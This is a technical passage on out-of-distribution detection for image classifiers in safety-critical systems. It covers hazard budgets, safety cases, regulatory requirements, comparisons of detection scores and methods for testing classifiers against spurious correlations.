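$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 74\% = 4.5\% + 7.4\% = 11.9\%$$

The detector passes even though it misses 740 of the 1,000 spurious OOD inputs. It misses 450 of the 9,000 conventional ones, so spurious inputs are a tenth of the total but account for 62% of the misses.

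The pass also depends on the mix of images chosen for the test. If a share $s$ of them is spurious, the average miss rate is $5\% + 69\% \times s$, which stays within 12% only if $s$ is at most 10.1%. In a test of 1,000 OOD images, replacing ten conventional images with ten spurious ones raises the expected average to 12.6%, so the same detector fails. On a road where 40% of the unknown objects are of the spurious kind, it would miss 32.6% of all unknown objects.

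Separate limits avoid this problem, and the sum shows how strict each one has to be. The numbers below are invented for the speed-limit reader and cover a million hours of driving, in which the safety analysis allows two dangerous increases in speed caused by unknown objects. Fine-grained inputs count only in their own row, whatever their surroundings, so that nothing is counted twice.

| Kind of OOD input | Encounters | Chance that a miss is dangerous | Dangerous events with no detector | Limit on misses | Dangerous events at the limit |
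|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 90,000 | 0.01% | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Spurious | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Fine-grained | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 20% | 1.00 |
| **Total** | 101,000 | | 19 | | 1.95 |

The detector with the 11.9% average would allow 0.45 dangerous events from conventional inputs and 3.7 from spurious ones, which together are more than twice the whole budget even without the fine-grained inputs. The budget can also justify a looser limit for a kind of input that is hard to detect, such as the 20% limit here, if the limits on the other kinds are strict enough to keep the total within budget. That choice should rest on this calculation and not simply on what the available detector achieves.

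The least reliable numbers in such a table are usually the encounter rates. It is hard to estimate how often a system leaves its designed conditions, which Hodge and colleagues list as an open challenge, and the events that matter most may be too rare or too dangerous to collect data on. The chance that a miss is dangerous is also easy to get wrong, because it applies only to inputs that the detector missed. The unknown objects that look most like a speed-limit sign may well be the hardest to detect and the most likely to receive a dangerous label. If so, an engineer who measures the chance of a dangerous label over all unknown objects would underestimate the risk.

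### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way to decide whether a system is safe enough. Someone must approve the safety case before deployment, and the operator must keep it up to date while the system is in use. For OOD detection, the safety case has to link the miss rates measured in a test to the harm the engineers identified at the start.

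Besides a good detector score, the case needs the ODD and the exact list of classes, since these decide what counts as OOD, and the reasoning behind each figure in the budget. It must also show that the training data suit the ODD. The York researchers say the data should be complete, relevant, accurate and balanced. "Relevant" means that the training set contains no OOD inputs. If some training images labelled as signs are really advertisements, a detector may learn to treat advertisements as familiar.

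Independent testers should then measure the miss rates and false refusals on data that the developers did not use for training, with a sample large enough to support the claim. Suppose that the detector misses 14 of 200 spurious test images, or 7%. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is nearly 11%, so the test has not shown that the detector meets a limit of 10%. Even if the detector misses nothing, the testers need 29 independent images to support a limit of 10%, and 59 to support a limit of 5%. Video frames of the same advertisement are not independent, so 200 of them count as little more than one image.

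Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. Conversely, an OOD input is not always dangerous. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a ground robot that avoids collisions using a model trained in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, the robot should carry on as normal, because ceiling colour is irrelevant to its task.

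After release, the safety argument can go out of date without any change to the classifier, for example if a town adopts a new road layout or advertisers start using round red designs. The safety case therefore needs evidence from operation, including a log of refusals and any misses discovered. If the log contains many more spurious inputs than the budget allowed for, the argument no longer holds, even if the detector performs as it did in the test.

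### A model requirement

The budget leads to a requirement that a supplier can build to and a tester can check. For the speed-limit reader, it could read as follows:

> The detector shall meet all of the following limits within the stated ODD, with the stated list of signs and at one fixed threshold. It shall accept at most 5% of conventional OOD inputs, 10% of spurious OOD inputs and, in any surroundings, 20% of fine-grained OOD inputs. It shall refuse at most 2% of images of known signs, and at most 5% of those that are taken at night or in rain or that show faded signs. It shall deliver its decision within 100 milliseconds of receiving the image, even in the worst case, on the car's own computer. For each error rate, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval shall lie within the limit. The test images shall be independent of those used to train the classifier, build the detector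 or set the threshold.

The words "one fixed threshold" prevent a supplier from quoting miss rates at a strict threshold and false refusals at a lenient one, since the car can run at only one threshold at a time. The test plan should also list the objects and places behind each kind of input, such as "advertisements on poles beside roads in the training data".

The wording avoids the term "false positive" because it is ambiguous. Hodge and colleagues suggest specifying "a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%". They count OOD as the positive class, so their false positive is a false refusal, not a missed OOD input.

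The limit on false refusals keeps the detector usable, because a detector that refuses everything has no misses. If the car passes 40 known signs an hour, a false refusal rate of 2% means 0.8 false refusals an hour, or 800,000 in a million hours. At the limits in the table, the detector would correctly refuse about 95,000 unknown objects in the same period, so roughly nine in ten refusals would be of known signs. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead its operators to distrust it. A false refusal can also be dangerous. If the car refuses a genuine "30" sign and carries on at 50, it creates the hazard that the detector was meant to prevent. The hazard analysis should therefore also cover what the car does after a refusal.

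The separate limit for night, rain and faded signs covers covariate shift. Without it, a tester could use only clear daytime photographs and report a low rate of false refusals, even if the detector wrongly refuses many signs at night.

Few research papers report response time, so it is easy to forget. Hodge and colleagues found that even fewer address the worst case, which matters more than the average when a car has to act on every image. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels 3.6 metres in 100 milliseconds. At its published speed, the component-based detector CoOD would take about two-thirds of a second to process each image, and the car would travel 24 metres in that time.

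### What laws and standards require

None of the rules below gives an engineer these limits. They differ in how closely they come to asking for OOD detection at all.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's online summary of the article, which is not legally binding, these systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not mention OOD detection. The Act comes closest in recital 75, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. The recital gives an example of a robustness measure, which is a mechanism that safely interrupts a system's operation when certain anomalies occur or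 when the system leaves predetermined boundaries.

A provider might satisfy the duty to declare accuracy with a figure measured on familiar inputs, but that figure would not measure performance on unfamiliar ones. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Until technical standards define "appropriate", a provider has to justify the limits it sets.

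Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

**Road vehicles.** The functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning components. A classifier that mistakes a Chinese sign for a European one has not malfunctioned in this sense, because it works as its developers built it. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, from the limits of a function or from foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous, and it requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level.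 Developers choose the acceptance criteria themselves, and can use a budget like the one above.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the approach of both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It covers how to derive safety requirements for AI, as well as data, the assurance argument and measures during operation. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO issues before a full standard exists.

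**Aviation.** Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under objective EXP-05, an applicant should design the system to monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution. Other objectives require the system to indicate a confidence level for its output, monitor whether the output and its confidence level stay within specified limits, and record the results.

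These objectives do not use the words "out-of-distribution", though EXP-05 comes close. An applicant could meet its wording with a system that is still vulnerable to spurious inputs. An unknown vehicle on a familiar runway in ordinary light lies within every range the system monitors, and one such image among thousands of normal ones hardly changes their distribution. The confidence check may not help either, since networks can be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Limits on missed detections for each kind of OOD input would close this gap.

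EASA's *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report written with the company Daedalean, has a section on OOD inputs in its chapter on safety assessment. It also covers run-time monitoring and OOD detection in its analysis of a system for detecting other aircraft.

Writing down the ODD is itself difficult. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes rigorously defining and verifying the ODD as a critical requirement of EASA's framework. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the framework gives only limited guidance on how to derive the ODD from assumptions about how the whole system will operate.

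Issue 02 states that it is not yet definitive guidance, and formal rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), and its announcement invited comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Removing the person who might notice a wrong answer raises $d_k$ in the budget, so the limits on misses have to become stricter.

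In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes 67 pages of recommendations covering a device's whole life, including its data, user interface and risks. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of lower-priority device guidance. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026.

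*AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that manufacturers are expected to monitor a device's performance after it reaches the market, to identify problems such as drift. Drift is a gradual change across many inputs, and a monitor for it can miss a single dangerous input. If a scanner's classifier can recognize only five diseases and a patient has a sixth, the hospital's average statistics will barely change, so the manufacturer needs a detector that checks each scan as it arrives.

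The FDA's final guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers plans that set out in advance how a manufacturer will modify an AI-enabled device and check the result. If the manufacturer adds the sixth disease to the classifier's list, the device should accept scans that it was previously right to refuse. The plan should therefore include measuring misses and false refusals again, even if the detector's code stays the same.

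## Choosing a detection score

A requirement limits a detector's errors but leaves the supplier free to choose the detection score. Most scores are *post-hoc*, meaning developers can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. Scores use different parts of the classifier, so they differ in what they require, how much computation they take and which unfamiliar inputs they miss.

An image classifier's earlier layers turn the pixels into several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the *features* $h$. The last layer computes the logits from the features, $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and offsets. A detection score can use the probabilities, the logits or the features, or it can come from a separate network.

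### Scores from the classifier's output

The usual baseline is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is simply the classifier's confidence:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

It needs only the logits and adds almost no computation. The *energy score* needs nothing more, but it keeps the total that the softmax divides by:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

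Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3. The softmax confidence is 54.6/58.3, or 93.6%, and the energy score is log 58.3, or 4.07. Another image has the logits (10, 7, 6). Each is 6 higher than before, which leaves the confidence at 93.6% but raises the energy score to 10.07. No threshold on softmax confidence can separate the two images, but if familiar images usually have energy scores around 10, a detector with an energy threshold of 7 would accept the second image and reject the first.

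The two scores are closely related, because

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \max_j z_j - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$$

When the confidence is near 100%, the last term is near zero and the energy score is almost the same as the largest logit. Some detectors use the largest logit alone, and in Regmi's tests they perform almost identically to energy. Both have an FPR95 of 59.2% on spurious Waterbirds inputs and 38.8% on conventional inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Softmax confidence has 60.4% and 29.9%, so keeping the overall level of the logits helps slightly on Waterbirds and hurts on CIFAR-10. Some papers define energy with the opposite sign, so it helps to check whether a high value means a familiar or an unfamiliar input.

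*ODIN* changes the softmax score in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence:

$$S(x;T) = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The detection score is $S(\tilde{x};T)$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the shift. The method relies on confidence rising more for inputs from known classes than for inputs from unknown ones.

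The temperature can change which of two images scores higher. At $T = 1$, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a confidence of 93.6% and the logits (4, 2, −6) give 88.1%. At $T = 1000$, they give 33.41% and 33.47%, so the order reverses. A high temperature makes the score depend mainly on how far the largest logit lies above the average of the logits, which is 2.3 for (4, 1, 0) and 4 for (4, 2, −6). With only two classes, the temperature cannot change the order, because the confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits.

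ODIN needs a forward pass, a backward pass to find the gradient and a second forward pass, so it takes roughly three times as long as ordinary classification. It can also fail to reject any out-of-distribution inputs at a usable threshold. On spurious Waterbirds inputs, Regmi reports an AUROC of 84.9%, better than the 77.2% for softmax confidence, but an FPR95 of 100%. Many tied scores at the bottom of the range could cause this.

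### Scores from the features

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest known class, taking into account how much the features normally vary. Developers pass the labelled training images through the network and compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each class $c$. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the variation around the class means. The score is

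$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c\, -(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

For example, a class might have two independent features, with variances of 4 and 1, and a mean at (0, 0). An image at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4 and scores −4. An image at (0, 3) has a squared distance of 9/1 = 9 and scores −9. The image at (0, 3) is closer to the mean in the ordinary sense but more unusual for this class, because the class varies less in that direction.

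A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training features from the distance to each class. This gives less weight to differences that have little to do with any particular class. In Regmi's test with unknown aircraft types, the variant lowered the FPR95 from 77.4% to 58.4%, compared with 63.8% for softmax confidence.

A *nearest-neighbour* score does not assume that each class forms a single cluster. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest:

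$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $\hat{h}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector, scaled to length 1 like $\hat{h}$. The score needs the training data but no labels. A million images with 2,048 features each, at four bytes per number, take up about 8 gigabytes. Comparing a new image with all of them takes about two billion multiplications, which may be too slow for a small computer in a car. Storing only a sample reduces both memory and computation, but it may leave rare known images without close neighbours, making the detector more likely to refuse them by mistake. NNGuide, a related detector, combines similarity to the neighbours with the energy score.

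### Reshaping the features

Some detectors change the features, recompute the logits and then use the energy score. *ReAct* caps every feature at a limit taken from the training data, because unfamiliar inputs often produce a few abnormally large features. *SCALE* multiplies all the features of an image by a factor that depends on how evenly they are spread. Guglielmo and Masana give the factor as $e^r$, with

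$$r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{h_j > P_p} h_j}, \qquad z' = W(e^{r}h) + b$$

where $P_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of that image's own features. The score is the energy of the new logits $z'$.

For example, let $p$ be 50, so that the denominator of $r$ sums only the larger half of the features. An image with features (6, 2, 1, 1) has $r = 10/8 = 1.25$, and SCALE multiplies its features by about 3.5. An image with features (3, 3, 2, 2) has $r = 10/6 \approx 1.67$, and SCALE multiplies its features by about 5.3. The more even set gets the larger boost. This separates familiar from unfamiliar images only if familiar ones usually have more even features.

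SCALE's theoretical argument for this assumes that the mean of the features divided by their standard deviation is higher for familiar images. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition failed in three of the four main set-ups in the OpenOOD benchmark. At many percentiles in those three, removing the small features, as the related method ASH does, separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than scaling did.

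SCALE also assumes that features are never negative. If some are, the factor no longer measures evenness. For the features (6, 2, −3, −4), the sum is 1 and the larger half adds up to 8, so $r$ is only 0.125, and a slightly lower sum would make it negative. Networks that end in ReLU units avoid this problem, but eight of the ten highly accurate ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list can produce negative features.

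### Scores from other networks

A vision-language model such as CLIP can check an image without using the deployed classifier. Let $v$ be its vector for the image and $t_y$ its vector for a caption naming class $y$, both of length 1. The formula for maximum concept matching (MCM), described earlier, is:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{v \cdot t_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{v \cdot t_{y'}/\tau}}$$

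The developers supply only the class names and a temperature $\tau$, with no training images. But the softmax still forces a choice between the known classes. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025), in *ClusterMine*, describe a family of detectors that avoid this by adding *negative labels*, which are names of things outside the known classes:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{pos}} e^{v \cdot t_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y \in \text{pos}} e^{v \cdot t_y/\tau} + \sum_{y \in \text{neg}} e^{v \cdot t_y/\tau}}$$

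The following invented similarities show the difference, with "boat" as the only negative label and $\tau = 0.05$:

| Image | "waterbird" | "landbird" | "boat" | MCM score | Score with the negative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 76.9% | 90.6% |
| Boat | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 69.0% | 22.6% |

Comparing an image with the names of possible OOD classes works well when the right name is included. One early method used the names of the actual OOD classes, which, as Adaloglou and colleagues point out, makes the task much easier. NegLabel takes the words least similar to the known class names from a large list. This should help it detect very different objects, but it probably excludes the names of similar ones, such as "hen" for a bird classifier.

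The results fit this expectation. With ImageNet as the known set and a large version of CLIP, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 2.5% on photographs of plants, compared with 16.2% for MCM. On ImageNet-OOD, whose unknown classes come from a larger version of ImageNet, NegLabel had the higher FPR95, at 62.6% compared with 47.4% for MCM.

*ClusterMine* does not need the known class names. It groups unlabelled training images by appearance, finds the best match for each image in a list of words, and labels each group with its most common word. These labels become the positive labels, and all other words on the list become negative ones. Its average FPR95 over six OOD sets was 25.3%, compared with 35.2% for MCM.

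CLIP requires running another network on every image. Its training data probably included many of the everyday objects used as unknowns in these tests, so good results on boats and plants are weak evidence that it would detect a new kind of tumour or a machine part that few captions describe.

Other separate networks learn the distribution of the training images and refuse inputs that look unlikely. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, object that such a score can detect a change without showing whether it matters to the classifier. Their own score is

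$$\Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f(x)$$

where $p$ is the estimated density of the training images, $f$ is the classifier's probability for its chosen class and $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$. The score averages zero on the training distribution if the estimate of $p$ is exact, and it responds mainly to changes that affect the classifier's output. This would help the robot that should ignore the colour of a ceiling. It could be dangerous with a boat on a lake if the classifier relies on the water, because the output may then hardly depend on the boat.

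### What each score needs

The table gives approximate computing requirements, derived from the formulas. A supplier should still measure the worst-case running time on the computer the product will use.

| Score | What it needs | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, energy | Logits | Almost none |
| ODIN | Logits, gradients and two settings | One backward and one forward pass |
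| Mahalanobis | Features and labelled training data | A small matrix calculation |
| Nearest neighbours | Features and stored training data | A search through the stored features |
| SCALE | Non-negative features, last-layer weights and one setting | Sorting the features and recomputing the logits |
| MCM | Class names and a vision-language model | A pass through another network |
| Negative labels | The same, plus a word list | Another network and thousands of comparisons |

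Access can settle the choice before accuracy does. If a supplier buys a classifier that returns only probabilities, it cannot compute the energy score.

### The ranking depends on the kind of input

Regmi compared 30 existing methods with his own, which retrains the classifier. Twenty of the 30 are post-hoc alternatives to softmax confidence. He ran six tests, using fine-grained inputs for aircraft and car classifiers, spurious inputs for Waterbirds and hair-colour classifiers, and conventional inputs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers. A different post-hoc score had the lowest FPR95 in each test.

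No post-hoc score beat softmax confidence in all six tests. fDBD came closest. It measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes, relative to their distance from the average training features. It beat softmax confidence in five tests and was level with it on hair colour, at 56.1% compared with 56.0%.

These six tests use different classifiers, so the kind of OOD input is not the only thing that changes between them. Regmi's supplementary results allow a cleaner comparison, because they also give the FPR95 of the same classifiers on conventional inputs:

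| Score | Waterbirds, conventional | Waterbirds, spurious | Cars, conventional | Cars, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Softmax confidence** | 50.9% | 60.4% | 18.1% | 58.2% |
| Energy | 50.5% | 59.2% | 13.3% | 59.4% |
| ODIN | 69.0% | 100.0% | 16.8% | 64.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.4% | 93.6% | 12.9% | 67.5% |
| NNGuide | 44.2% | 53.7% | 6.1% | 61.1% |
| ReAct | 47.0% | 56.4% | 4.2% | 45.5% |
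| SCALE | 23.8% | 36.5% | 0.7% | 79.8% |

On conventional inputs to the car classifier, every alternative in the table beats softmax confidence. On unknown types of car, only ReAct beats it, although energy does only slightly worse, and the difference is within the variation between training runs. SCALE drops from the best of the seven scores to the worst. An engineer who tested this classifier only on conventional inputs would have chosen SCALE, which accepts four out of five unknown cars. Some researchers argue that scores like these measure the wrong thing for such inputs.

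In Regmi's table, ASH has an FPR95 of 36.7% on spurious Waterbirds inputs and 86.4% on fine-grained aircraft. SCALE shows the same pattern, with 36.5% and 90.5%, but its aircraft figure may be a copying error, since the whole entry, including the AUROC and the margins, is identical to the one for another method, GradNorm.

A score can perform very differently on two tests for reasons other than the kind of input. KL matching (KLM) compares all of an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. It had the lowest FPR95 of the post-hoc scores on CIFAR-10, at 18.2%, but 97.7% on spurious Waterbirds inputs, which have familiar backgrounds. Regmi reports 98.0% for conventional inputs to the same two-class classifier, so KLM fails with this classifier whether or not the background is familiar.

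### How conventional benchmarks mislead

Researchers conventionally benchmark OOD detection by training a classifier on one dataset and taking the OOD inputs from others. They assume the datasets share no classes, but a photograph labelled as a kitchen or a street can contain many objects from the classifier's training classes.

Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate by Bitterwolf and colleagues that almost 60% of a widely used Places test set overlaps with ImageNet. Suppose that this means 60% of the images show a known class, and that a perfect detector accepts 95% of them, as it does with other known images. Its measured FPR95 would be

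$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 0\% = 57\%$$

although it has not missed a single unknown object. Its AUROC would be only 70%, because the scores of the mislabelled images would be no lower than those of other known images. A detector with a measured FPR95 of 30% would look much better, but it would have to refuse at least half of the images of known classes to achieve that figure.

Researchers have since made cleaner test sets. For NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", they inspected images by hand and removed those that contained objects from ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-OOD also relies on careful manual selection. Adaloglou and colleagues found both sets much harder than the plant photographs. MCM's FPR95 was 49.0% on NINCO and 47.4% on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 16.2% on the plants. Both sets were checked only against ImageNet's classes, so a supplier with a different list of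 classes would need to inspect the images again.

A test can also be too easy. House numbers look so unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 that a detector can separate them by their general appearance. Regmi found that, with a CIFAR-10 classifier, KLM had an FPR95 of 7.5% on house numbers, much better than the 25.8% of the softmax confidence baseline. On the harder test, CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar to CIFAR-10's but show other objects, KLM was much worse than the baseline, at 90.6% compared with 53.1%.

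An average can hide large differences between test sets. With the same classifier, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers had an FPR95 of 1.3% on handwritten digits and 94.2% on Places. Its average FPR95 over five conventional test sets was 55.6%.

Another problem is that ODIN, ReAct and SCALE all have settings that must be tuned. Regmi followed the OpenOOD procedure, which chooses settings by their AUROC on a validation set of OOD images. The published results therefore rely on the developer already having suitable examples of unknown inputs. Choosing settings by AUROC can also leave a poor FPR95, as it did for ODIN on Waterbirds.

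A detector's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When Adaloglou and colleagues increased NegLabel's number of negative labels from 10,000 to 40,000, its average FPR95 fell from 42.2% to 35.3%, which moved it from clearly worse than MCM to about equal. Tuning only one of two detectors on OOD images could easily reverse their ranking.

OpenOOD reduces some of these problems by testing all detectors with the same trained networks and data splits. Its ImageNet test includes NINCO and SSB-Hard, a set of closely related classes, as well as plants, textures and varied web images. This makes published comparisons fairer, but a supplier cannot use the benchmark to learn how often each kind of input will occur in its own product.

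### The network changes the ranking too

Even a fair ranking of detectors may not apply to another network. Guglielmo and Masana tested detectors on ImageNet classifiers with different *backbones*, the parts of a network that produce the features. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, SCALE was the best of the eight detectors they compared, with an average FPR95 of 34.0%, against 50.5% for plain energy. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, SCALE's FPR95 rose to 89.5% and energy's to 88.5%. ReAct's rose less, from 42.5% to 66.2%.

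Their own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), had 40.9% on ResNet-50 and 55.2% on ViT-B/16. RAS sorts an image's features by size and replaces the largest with the average largest value from the training images, the next with the average next-largest value, and so on. It has no settings to tune and allows negative features. It was not the best detector on every network, but its performance dropped much less than SCALE's when the backbone changed.

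Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a vision transformer. They used CLIP to group the OOD sets by distance from the known images. On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit did best on near sets, while scores based on the geometry of the features, including fDBD and NNGuide, did better on distant ones. On the transformer, no family of scores dominated the near sets. On more distant sets, the leading scores included several that measure the error in reconstructing a new image's features from the main directions of variation in the training features.

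Scores based on probabilities, including softmax confidence, were best at finding images from known classes that the classifier had mislabelled. A system may therefore need softmax confidence to catch these errors and another score to detect unknown classes.

The best detection score can depend on how a network was trained, even when its architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues, who applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. No detector was best for all of them. Adaloglou and colleagues cite *ImageNet-OOD* for the finding that no score consistently beats softmax confidence on ordinary classifiers.

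Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict suitable scores without any OOD data. They measured how tightly each class's features cluster around their mean and how well those means align with the last layer's weights. They used these measurements on VGG-13 networks to learn how to shortlist scores for individual ResNet-18 networks. The gap to the best possible result was 55% to 80% smaller with the best score on each shortlist than with the strongest single score used for every network.

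Part of this gain comes from having several scores to choose from, because the shortlists contained about eight of the 22. On near sets, the gap to the best possible result was 2.08 for the strongest single score, 1.46 for a random shortlist of the same size and 0.93 for the predicted shortlist. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. The method may reduce testing somewhat on closely related convolutional networks, but someone still has to test the shortlist to find the best score.

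### A procedure for choosing

1. **Remove the scores that cannot run.** Check whether the classifier gives access to logits, features and gradients, whether labelled training data are available and how much time the detector has. Leave out SCALE if the network can produce negative features.
2. **Keep softmax confidence and add a few different candidates.** Energy or ReAct, fDBD and a nearest-neighbour score are a reasonable start. Add a vision-language score if ordinary words describe the classes and the computer can run another network.
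3. **Tune and test on different unknown classes.** Choose all settings on one group of OOD inputs, then fix them and measure performance on another group from different sources. If no suitable OOD inputs are available for tuning, prefer scores without sensitive settings.
4. **Test the exact network that will go into the product.** Report the misses for each kind of OOD input separately, and include known classes in unfamiliar conditions when measuring false refusals. Train the network several times if possible, because a small difference between two scores may disappear in another run.
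5. **Compare the remaining scores by the harm they would allow.** Reject any score that exceeds a limit in the requirement. If several pass, use the hazard budget to choose between them.

Ranking detection scores by total misses can give a different order from ranking them by the hazard budget. This example combines the car classifier's miss rates with the invented encounter rates for the speed-limit reader, leaving out spurious inputs. In a million hours, SCALE would miss about 1,400 unknown objects and ReAct about 4,300. But SCALE would allow more dangerous events, 4.1 compared with ReAct's 2.7, because more of its misses would be fine-grained, and those are 50 times as likely to be dangerous.

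Both exceed the budget of two and miss far more than the permitted 20% of fine-grained inputs, so neither would be acceptable. The developers would have to improve the detector or change what the system does with the detector's answers. If they retrain the classifier, they should compare the scores again, because a different one may work better with the new features.

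## Testing with unknown objects in familiar surroundings

A detector that rejects a photo of a cat indoors may still accept one of a boat on a lake if the classifier associates lakes with a known class. To measure this weakness, a tester needs images of unknown objects in surroundings that the classifier associates with its classes. Public datasets rarely contain suitable images because these associations differ between training sets. The tester must find out which features of the surroundings affect the classifier, then collect images that have those features but show no known class.

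### Listing candidate features

Testers first search the training data for anything that appears with a class but does not determine it, such as the background, a second object, the lighting or a mark left by the camera. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) lists several examples from public medical datasets. Colourful band-aids tend to appear near benign skin lesions, and rulers or skin markers beside malignant ones. Insertion tubes appear mainly in images of healthy digestive tracts. Chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts show pacemakers more often than those of healthy patients.

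People who know how the images were produced will think of more candidates than a programmer working alone. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia-detection network that relied on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays. The markers predicted pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. A radiographer would probably have listed these markers as candidates.

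The tester should also keep features that are equally common in every class. These features cannot help the classifier choose between classes, but they can still make an unknown input look familiar.

### Finding which features the classifier uses

The simplest check is to divide labelled images by class and candidate feature and measure accuracy in each group, as Sagawa and colleagues did with Waterbirds. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for such features in text classifiers, turns this into a statistical test. It measures how often the model predicts the class associated with a feature on examples that contain the feature but do not belong to that class. It then compares this rate with the rate on examples without the feature.

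Suppose a network labels 120 of 400 landbirds on water as waterbirds, but only 20 of 400 landbirds on land. The rates are 30% and 5%. The pooled rate is 17.5%, so the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.05}{\sqrt{0.175 \times 0.825 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{400}\right)}} \approx 9.3$$

Any value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so the network almost certainly treats water as a sign of a waterbird. However, the most informative groups are often the smallest. With only 56 images in a group, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

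Comparing versions of the same image with and without a feature avoids differences between groups of images. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) covered the rulers and annotations in 478 medical images with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, then checked whether the diagnosis changed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead describes adding a coloured patch to the corner of some training images of dogs, and later adding the same patch to test images of ships. The more dog images had the patch in training, the more ships the network misclassified.

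The first two checks work only for features already on the list. An attribution map shows how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's answer, so it can reveal a feature that nobody suspected. Because no one can inspect thousands of maps, a program called SpRAy groups similar ones, and a person looks at each group. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images lack the usual link between feature and class.

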